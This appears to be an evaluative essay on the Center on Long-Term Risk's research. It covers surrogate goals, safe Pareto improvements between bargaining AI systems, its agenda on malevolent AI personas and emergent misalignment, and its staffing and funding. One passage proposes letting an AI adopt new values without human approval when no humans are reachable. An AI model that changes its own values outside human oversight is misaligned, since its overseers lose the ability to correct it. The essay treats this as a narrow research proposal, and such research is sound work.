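Caspar Oesterheld first proposed *surrogate goals* in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Suppose criminals might threaten to destroy a company's data centre unless its AI pays them. The company could design the AI to care slightly more about a worthless digital picture than about the data centre. The criminals would then threaten the picture instead, and the AI would pay as much or as little as before. But if the criminals carried out their threat, the company would lose only the picture.

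Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea to *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. They could agree in advance that if such demands clash, they will simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting a real one.

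In the table, the resource is worth 100, each side is equally likely to win a war, and a real war would destroy 80% of the resource. The winner takes whatever is left.

| Demands | Result if they would fight | Result if they would simulate the war |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 10 each, on average | 50 each, on average |

Neither side has to lower its demand or agree about what would be fair. But the improvement is only "safe" if the demands stay the same, and making conflict less harmful could raise them. Suppose an agent can demand either 60 or 40 and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side will demand 60. If a clash means real war, the agent gets 35 on average by demanding 60, so it does better to accept 40. If a clash means a simulated war, it gets 55 on average by demanding 60. An opponent that would have received 60 now gets a simulated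 war worth 50, so it might refuse to join. Much of DiGiovanni's theoretical work is about this problem. One proposed condition is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to join.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demand. In the example, this would guarantee each side at least 40. CLR is now checking how far the result depends on those assumptions.

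CLR started drafting proposals for AI companies in 2025. It expects advanced AI to discover safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an earlier decision could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by letting the AI adopt one without approval when it can't reach any humans.

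At a workshop in February 2026, outside participants told CLR that it needed clearer concepts, as well as tests that could catch models making obvious mistakes. CLR included both in the agenda it published in April. DiGiovanni now plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements, and to write an accessible case for the companies' technical staff. By mid-year, however, CLR reported that a severe staff shortage was holding the work back.

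### Whether the early work was necessary

The case is strongest for surrogate goals. The 2026 agenda still relies on Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition and on the example of surrogate goals, and CLR could hardly have written its proposals without this theory. But CLR might not have had to develop it alone, since Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. The theory also took ten years to get from a first draft to a plan for approaching companies. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of h = 0.2 a year, a ten-year project has a 14% chance of being finished in time, compared with 61% at h = 0.05.

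The connection is looser for malevolence. The essay on dictators helped CLR notice a danger, and CLR's later work on spite borrowed several hypotheses from research on people. But the essay's proposals for screening leaders did not lead to the experiments on language models, which needed machine learning skills and outside collaborators. The persona agenda reduces the human case to a brief comparison with the harm that powerful people with such traits can do. CLR's earlier interest in malevolence probably had more effect on which questions it asked about emergent misalignment than on whether researchers discovered the phenomenon.

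CLR's concern with extreme suffering came from its research on ethics, and it is why CLR treats a cruel AI as much worse than an indifferent one. A cruel AI is worse on most moral views, but without that concern CLR might have worked on extinction like most other groups. CLR may not have needed all 24 ethics outputs, since the essays on whether physics contains suffering have no visible connection to its present agendas.

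Malevolence and surrogate goals make the early research look more productive than it was, because they are the ideas that survived. Of the nine groups of topics that the foundation left out of its 2020 agenda, only malevolence has become one of CLR's two main agendas. In 2017 CLR's predecessor published a long paper on another early idea, that people should cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe whom they can never contact. CLR returned to this idea several times, but a 2024 post on CLR's list gives reasons to doubt that it should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems.

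### What CLR gave up

CLR's experiments succeeded during a difficult period for the organisation. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Cook and Taylor took over. Taylor, who had co-written the plan for the experiments, left in August. Daniel Tan, first author on the inoculation prompting paper, joined the team from the 2025 summer fellowship but began a sabbatical in May 2026 to work with another alignment group, a move that may be permanent. CLR has not said that the new direction caused any of these departures, but research that outsiders recognise may help staff find other jobs as well as help an organisation hire.

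CLR did less to build a community of people interested in s-risks, which it attributed to staff departures in 2024 and 2025. It kept its fellowship, an introductory course and career advice, but gave its other community work lower priority. The 2025 fellowship attracted a record number of applicants, and CLR accepted four so that it could supervise them well. To expand again in 2026, it sought $400,000 for hiring, computing and reserves. The money would help pay for one to three researchers to run experiments, one strategy researcher and a community coordinator.

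The 2026 fellowship shows how CLR now divides its attention, with six of the eight fellows working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on strategy. In June CLR also created a programme for affiliates, who can independently pursue subjects outside its main agendas. CLR can therefore support individual exploration again, with less need to build a permanent team for each subject.

CLR also continued its strategic research but has kept much of it private, including work on when attempts to reduce s-risks might backfire and when CLR could safely implement its own proposals. It has published a summary of some of this work and may have good reasons to withhold the rest, since a detailed account of how to make AI malevolent could be dangerous. But other researchers can repeat CLR's experiments on language models far more easily than they can check its reasons for thinking those experiments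 will reduce s-risks.
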